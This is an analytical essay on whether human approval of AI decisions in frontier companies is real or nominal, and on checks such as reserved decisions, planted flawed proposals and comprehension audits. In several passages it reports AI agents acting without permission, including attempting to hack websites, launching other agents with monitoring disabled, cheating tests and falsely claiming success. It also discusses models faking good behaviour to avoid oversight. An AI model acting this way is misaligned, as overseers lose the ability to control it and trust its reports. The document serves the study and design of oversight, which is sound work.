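The chief executive in this scenario passes the counterfactual test. She would reject a plan that didn't serve her, so she has real authority over her AI. Any nominal approval would come from the board or the government officials who are supposed to oversee her. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a small group holds this position instead of one person. A summary of the scenario classifies it as an ["OpenBrain Committee takeover"] because the superintelligence is aligned with the committee and gives its members power over the fate of humanity.

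Outsiders might easily mistake a power grab by the chief executive for a rubber-stamp scenario, because in both she announces one AI-written plan after another. A leader who wanted to avoid blame could truthfully say that the AI had recommended the plans. The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. Making AI more obedient to the chief executive protects her against a misaligned adviser but makes a power grab easier. Training it to refuse illegal orders makes a power grab harder but gives it some real authority over what she can do.

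### What each type predicts

The table compares the three types in their pure form. Its entries follow from the arguments above and are predictions, not findings.

| | Takeover | Rubber stamp | Leader's power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a visible break? | Yes, when the AI acts, though possibly too late | No, because positions and procedures stay the same | Probably, when the leader defies a board, court or election |
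| Is deception needed? | Yes, by the AI | No | Usually, by the leader |
| Who consents? | Nobody consents to losing control | Leaders consent to one proposal at a time | The leader does, but the people she overrides don't |
| What are the warning signs? | Agents evade monitoring, behave differently in tests or act without permission | Leaders spend less time on each proposal, change less and can't explain what they signed | One person has private access to the best models, or checks on her disappear |
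| Can people reverse it? | Only before the AI can win | Yes at first, but the cost rises as skills and alternatives disappear | While others can still remove the leader or cut off her AI |
| What is the remedy? | Alignment research, monitoring and the ability to shut AI down | Time and expertise for judging proposals, limits on delegation and a second capable AI | Rules on access, shared control and AI that refuses illegal orders |

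The race ending of *AI 2027* matches the rubber-stamp column on consent and the takeover column on deception. The leaders in that scenario would have seen warning signs from both columns. The signs of takeover came first, in the safety team's memo about Agent-4.

Remedies for takeover mostly concern the AI itself, while remedies for rubber-stamp approval concern the company that uses it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for society as a whole. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Much of the effort to manage it would therefore have to focus on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

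Good results on alignment tests are reassuring about takeover but give little evidence of whether approval is nominal. They could even make nominal approval more likely, since leaders have less reason to read the proposals of an AI that has passed every test. The rubber-stamp argument is also hard to test. As the table shows, it predicts no visible break and no deception, so a lack of incidents can't count against it. Nor would it be confirmed if leaders changed fewer proposals, since that would also happen if the AI were simply getting better. Its defenders need to say what would prove them wrong, which could be leaders who can explain and criticise what they sign, or a company that cuts back its use of agents for several months without losing its position.

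### Which type the incidents of 2026 resemble

Pistillo and colleagues describe the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 as the first real-world series of "bounded Loss of Control" incidents, meaning events that could cause great damage but that people can contain, possibly at great cost. The incidents involved all the leading AI companies and began with agents they were using internally. Some agents tried to hack government websites and other companies.

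These incidents resemble small parts of a takeover scenario more than rubber-stamping, because the agents acted without permission. They support the premise that developers build systems that do things nobody intended, but they give much less support to the rest of the takeover argument. An agent may break into a computer because that helps with its task, without any lasting goal of gaining power, and the companies were able to stop the agents once they discovered what the agents were doing. Christiano predicted that AI systems would sometimes fail visibly before any larger catastrophe. He worried that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never get a medium-sized warning.

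The incidents are poor evidence for or against rubber-stamping. A company could have no unauthorised actions because its agents have learned to request approval and its leaders routinely give it. How leaders respond to an incident is more informative. The pauses of 2026 required real sacrifices, whereas OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027* settle for quick fixes to Agent-4.

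## When relying on AI decisions is justified, and how to test human approval

Adding human review in response to every worry about AI can make a company's decisions worse. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 proposals, 20 of which have a serious flaw. A reviewer stops 12 of the flawed proposals but also mistakenly rejects 5% of the 980 sound ones, or 49. Her review improves the outcome only if a flawed proposal does more than about four times as much harm as a sound one does good.

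A routine experiment rarely meets that standard, because a bad one mostly wastes some computing time, but deploying a model that might be misaligned can easily meet it. The standard rises as AI improves. If only two proposals in 1,000 had a flaw, and the reviewer still caught 60% of flaws, the harm would have to be about 40 times the benefit. The case for relying on AI is therefore strongest for small decisions that people can undo, and weakest for authorization.

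Time is another reason to rely on AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that making very capable AI safe could take a huge amount of work, and that people are too slow and too few to do it quickly. If AI speeds up capability research while people do safety research without it, safety falls behind. He wants AI to match the best human experts at safety research as soon as it safely can. Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it could then help people with the rest of the work.

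Carlsmith doesn't think this requires people to give up their role. They could evaluate the research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, so the work wouldn't have to wait for them. This gives them real authority as long as they can recognise problems.

### What a company would need to know first

Giving a task to AI makes a company safer than keeping people in charge if the AI is better than those people at everything the task requires, and at least as trustworthy. To be trustworthy here, the AI must be about as safe as it appears and stay that way until it finishes the task. Staff also make mistakes, and some care more about their colleagues' approval than about getting the answer right, so an imperfectly aligned AI could still be the safer choice.

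Capability is the easier of the two to demonstrate. Staff could work with the AI for several months and see whether it is more competent and reliable than they are, even when colleagues try hard to make it fail. The company could also train a model on data that leaves out a year of safety research, then ask it to rediscover that year's results. People can grade its results because they already know the answers, but this is weaker evidence of how the AI would do on questions that nobody has answered.

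To show that the AI is trustworthy, the company has to rule out that it is faking good behaviour. If it isn't faking, a sudden change when it takes over decisions would be surprising, and behaving safely includes watching for harmful changes in itself and in other agents. But months of good behaviour aren't enough to rule out faking, because a misaligned AI that wanted the job would also behave well.

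The company could instead ask whether more human research would change its mind. Closely supervised agents would first do the equivalent of several years' work on whether people should hand over the task. Staff would then pick arguments from the results, raise objections and ask to see where in the records the agents had considered them. If the agents had already tested everything the staff could think of, further human effort would add little. This is a sensible way to check work that nobody has time to read in full. However, staff would also run out of objections if they had lost the knowledge needed to raise them, so the company would need separate evidence that they could still question the work well.

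Carlsmith's conditions overlap with these. People must be able to evaluate the AI's research. The AI must not be scheming against them, or they must be able to get good work from it anyway, which he finds "quite scary". The company must also commit enough time, staff, data and computing power. He thinks any of these conditions could plausibly fail, but sees "a real shot" at success.

Carlsmith's optimism depends on the kind of research. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Other work resembles normal science, where researchers can test a hypothesis or check a proof. People evaluate conceptual research, including much of philosophy and forecasting, mainly by thinking hard about it, and their record of settling such questions is poor. Carlsmith expects AI to take over testable safety research first. People could then use that work to improve how they evaluate conceptual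 research.

Some evidence supports the first step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train particular failures, such as deception and sycophancy, out of a model. Their best methods could outperform the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Starting the agents from ideas written by people didn't measurably improve their results on this task. The comparison with the researchers favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against people's one-shot ideas. People had also already identified the failures and agreed on how to measure them, which is often the harder part.

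### Errors from an honest AI

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) argues that even an AI that hides nothing could lead a company to a convincing but catastrophically wrong view of a model's safety. The paper considers a company in which each generation of agents researches whether the next is safe, and people use the results to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

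Nobody can directly measure whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, because that would mean giving it the chance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour that matters. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. On harder questions, whole fields have been wrong for decades, as physicists were when they believed that light travelled through an aether. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but a company that deploys a dangerous model by mistake may not get the chance to correct its error.

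People can also misjudge the combined weight of evidence even when each piece is sound. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten research papers then each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and an executive reading their summaries may not notice. She could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but she would then be relying on that agent's judgment.

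Human researchers share assumptions and make mistakes too, so this is only an argument against relying on AI if AI makes these problems worse. Bowkis and colleagues think it will. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being secretly tested. Some correct arguments about very capable AI may also be too difficult for any person to follow.

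They also point to dishonest work by recent models. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and the figures don't measure how often people were deceived. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas a chief scientist reading a report on an open question doesn't know the answer in advance.

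Bowkis and colleagues still see possible ways to automate safety research. Developers might train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. But people who can't judge the hard task can't confirm that the skill has carried over, and they still have to combine the smaller judgments correctly. This makes the capability condition hard to meet, because a company can't show that AI is better than its staff at a task if it can't reliably score either of them. For now, the evidence supports deliberately relying on AI for testable research much more than for deciding whether a model is safe.

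### Choosing to rely on AI or drifting into it

An executive who has decided to rely on AI may sign as quickly as one who has stopped reading. Telling them apart requires looking at what the company did before the signature and what it could still do afterwards.

When a company deliberately hands over decisions to an AI system, it names the decisions, the system and the person who approved the change. A company can also drift into handing over decisions without anyone choosing to. For example, agents might complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, which is about 20 years of full-time human work. Someone may still have to press a button before each deployment, but that person couldn't know whether the agents had faked the safety results.

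The company also gathers its evidence before it hands over decisions, while people can still check the AI's work against their own. Evidence gathered afterward comes largely from the AI agents that do and monitor the work, so it is less independent. It helps to write down in advance which results would count against the AI, because people who already depend on it have a reason to explain away bad results.

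A deliberate handoff might slow AI progress, although people usually expect the opposite. Companies may give AI control because a rival leaves them too little time to act. An aligned AI would also see the danger in moving too fast, and it might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown, especially if the AI systems on each side could inspect each other. It might also return decisions to people if it judged the handoff a mistake or had dealt with the most urgent dangers.

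This is a hopeful possibility, but not a reason to expect a slowdown. It requires the AI to be aligned with people's interests rather than the company's market position, and rivals' AI to seek a deal. Nobody can yet read a model's internal workings well enough to verify its commitments. Progress could just as easily become much faster. But because AI might return decisions to humans, companies should keep the people and institutions that would take them over.

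The last feature of a deliberate choice is that people can revoke it, which may be hard once they are out of practice at making the decisions themselves. Someone who only reviews other people's solutions gets little experience of finding solutions, deciding under pressure and living with the result. Her comments may still sound competent long after she has lost the ability to do the work herself. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes this loss, and paying people to stay in practice looks like a waste.

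Revoking the choice can mean stopping the AI or taking over its work. Stopping it requires authority and a reason to act, but not much technical skill, as long as the AI doesn't resist. Taking over requires people who can do the work. A company might avoid needing them by going back to an older AI that it understands better, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but progress would then be slower.

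A company could test this by temporarily taking agents away from one team. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when the expert on an important system leaves, two months is a reasonable time for the remaining staff to relearn it. The same limit could apply to agents. If the staff still couldn't run the company's safety tests without agents after two months, the company couldn't realistically take that work back. Two months is also long enough to fall behind in a race. If a company started level with a rival and stood still for two months while the rival's AI doubled in capability every four months, it would end up with 71% of the rival's capability.

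So people can still stop an AI after they lose the skill to understand its work, but only for as long as the company can operate without it.

### Decisions reserved for people

The simplest safeguard is a published list of decisions that AI may not make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest including large training runs, internal and external deployments, any weakening of the oversight of agents, and the choice of which version of a model to develop further. The list would also include decisions to delay or pause work for safety reasons, shut down agents, and retire models. Companies would report every case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway.

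Without such a list, a company can gradually move decisions from people to AI without breaking any rule. The list makes this shift easier to see, because the company has to change it to move a decision, and outsiders can ask why.

But a list protects only formal authority, and it depends on how its terms are defined. If people must approve any experiment that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, agents could run ten experiments just below the limit and reach the same result. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can use without asking.

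Agents may also break the rules. Agents at OpenAI have launched other agents with monitoring switched off, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring. Software that blocks risky actions stops only what someone has defined as risky, and users can often add exceptions. If the software fails, an agent can keep making decisions reserved for people until someone notices and steps in.

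### Planting flawed proposals

A company can test whether its approvers would refuse a bad decision by hiding a few flawed proposals among the real ones, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, and counting the refusals. A list of approvers shows only who has to approve a decision. Hiding flawed proposals is the closest thing to a direct measurement of real authority, because it creates the bad proposals that the counterfactual test treats as hypothetical.

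Other industries already test people with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-rays of real bags to see how often screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories face sanctions if they don't process test samples, whose contents are known to the regulator but not to the laboratory, alongside real patients' samples.

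Frontier AI companies would find it harder to get a precise result, because their leaders make far fewer decisions than an airport screener. Suppose a company plants 20 flawed proposals over a year and its chief scientist refuses three, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true refusal rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 3% to 38%. The result is still useful, since even 38% would be alarmingly low for decisions that could do severe harm. But if she refused five the following year, the company couldn't tell whether she had improved.

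Good scores are also hard to interpret. If she refused all 20, the interval would run from 83% to 100%, so she might still miss one bad proposal in six. To narrow the interval around 15% to roughly 10–21%, the company would need about 200 planted proposals. It could reach that number by testing many managers who approve ordinary experiments, but hardly by testing a chief executive who approves a few deployments a year.

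The company also has to count how often the chief scientist refuses sound proposals, because someone who refused everything would catch every planted flaw. If she refused 15% of the flawed proposals and 15% of the sound ones, her decisions would be unrelated to the proposals' quality.

The company should report its human reviewers' results separately from those of its AI monitors. Suppose the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted flaws and the reviewers catch 15% of the other ten. About 8.5% of the flaws would get through, compared with 10% if nobody read the proposals, so the combined figure would look almost as good without any human review.

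The hardest part is choosing the flaws. A weapon in a suitcase has a known shape, whereas experts may disagree about whether a research strategy is bad. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training leaves the errors people tend to miss, flaws that staff invent are probably easier to spot than real ones. They suggest a more realistic exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could also use finished projects that the AI hasn't seen, where they already know which conclusions were right.

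Pistillo and colleagues expect planted tests to overstate how well people detect real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. This matters less if reviewers cannot tell which proposals are planted, since they then have to treat every proposal as a possible test. The company would also need a reliable way to cancel an approved planted proposal before an agent starts to carry it out.

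### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding instead of their refusals. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. After studying it, they call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers explain what they did and why, as in a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

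For each important aspect, there must be at least one person who knows about it, but no single person has to know everything. How much each person needs to know depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its research decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
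| Limited | What happens inside the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The auditors give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for filling the gaps. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw what the unit has already released. Researchers can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Failing must not affect anyone's performance review, so that staff have less reason to bluff.

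Most measures of AI use don't include consequences like these, so they give a company no rule for when to stop. The consequences may also encourage people to check AI's work, as accountability did in the flight-simulator experiments.

A modest number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's research would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90. Auditors can improve their odds of finding failures by concentrating on work that shows signs of little human attention, though they then learn less about the company as a whole.

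Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may go easy on it, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a rule that a company can't choose its own auditor. Researchers might cram, so the notice is short and auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. Under competitive pressure, companies might gradually weaken the audits, and the best protection would be a requirement that binds every company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used the method in practice and that their grading standards are immature.

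A person's fluent explanation of a decision could come from the AI. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their choices, and would probably have passed an audit. Auditors could check for this by asking what alternatives the team considered and what evidence would have changed its mind.

The lowest tier leaves a larger gap, because a team could describe its training method perfectly, pass the audit and have no idea whether the resulting model was safe. Whether a model is misaligned depends on why it behaves as it does, but nobody can yet fully explain that, so it would be unfair to fail a team for not knowing.

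Someone may also understand a bad proposal and still approve it. OpenBrain's committee and Krafton's chief executive both went ahead after hearing the main objections. Audits and planted proposals therefore complement each other. An audit can show that the researchers closest to the work understand it, while planted proposals can show whether the executives above them would stop it.

### What companies and laws require

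By late 2026 no frontier AI company had publicly adopted any of these three checks in full. Companies have come closest to adopting the check that reserves decisions for people, since senior executives at Anthropic and OpenAI already decide on deployments. But Pistillo and colleagues observe that it remains unclear which decisions either company would reserve for people however capable AI became. Anthropic is still only considering a requirement to reserve decisions in this way.

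Neither company has published a test of its human approvers that used planted proposals. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Both companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that overseers understand the AI systems they oversee. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. It doesn't specify how well they must understand this, and the overseers of a system that meets the requirement may still not understand it.

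The Act may not cover AI that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats this as an open question. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which could include using them for their own research. It also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Agents that build the next model do research, but they also build a product, so whether the Act covers them depends largely on how broadly courts read the exemption.

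California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies more clearly. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. But Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much of their AI R&D they have handed over to AI systems. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, but those levels don't show whether human approval is nominal.

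Regulators in other fields certify people's knowledge, for example by requiring operators of American nuclear plants to pass examinations. Bodkin and colleagues point out that engineers understand the principles of these plants well, which isn't true of frontier AI. Even American bank regulators, who have long supervised how banks use statistical models, left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised 2026 guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving".

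Voluntary commitments offer the most promising opening for comprehension audits, which test what staff understand. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes comprehension audits, but evaluators with that access could carry them out. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot at one company, which would have to respond to the auditors' findings but wouldn't have to stop any work.
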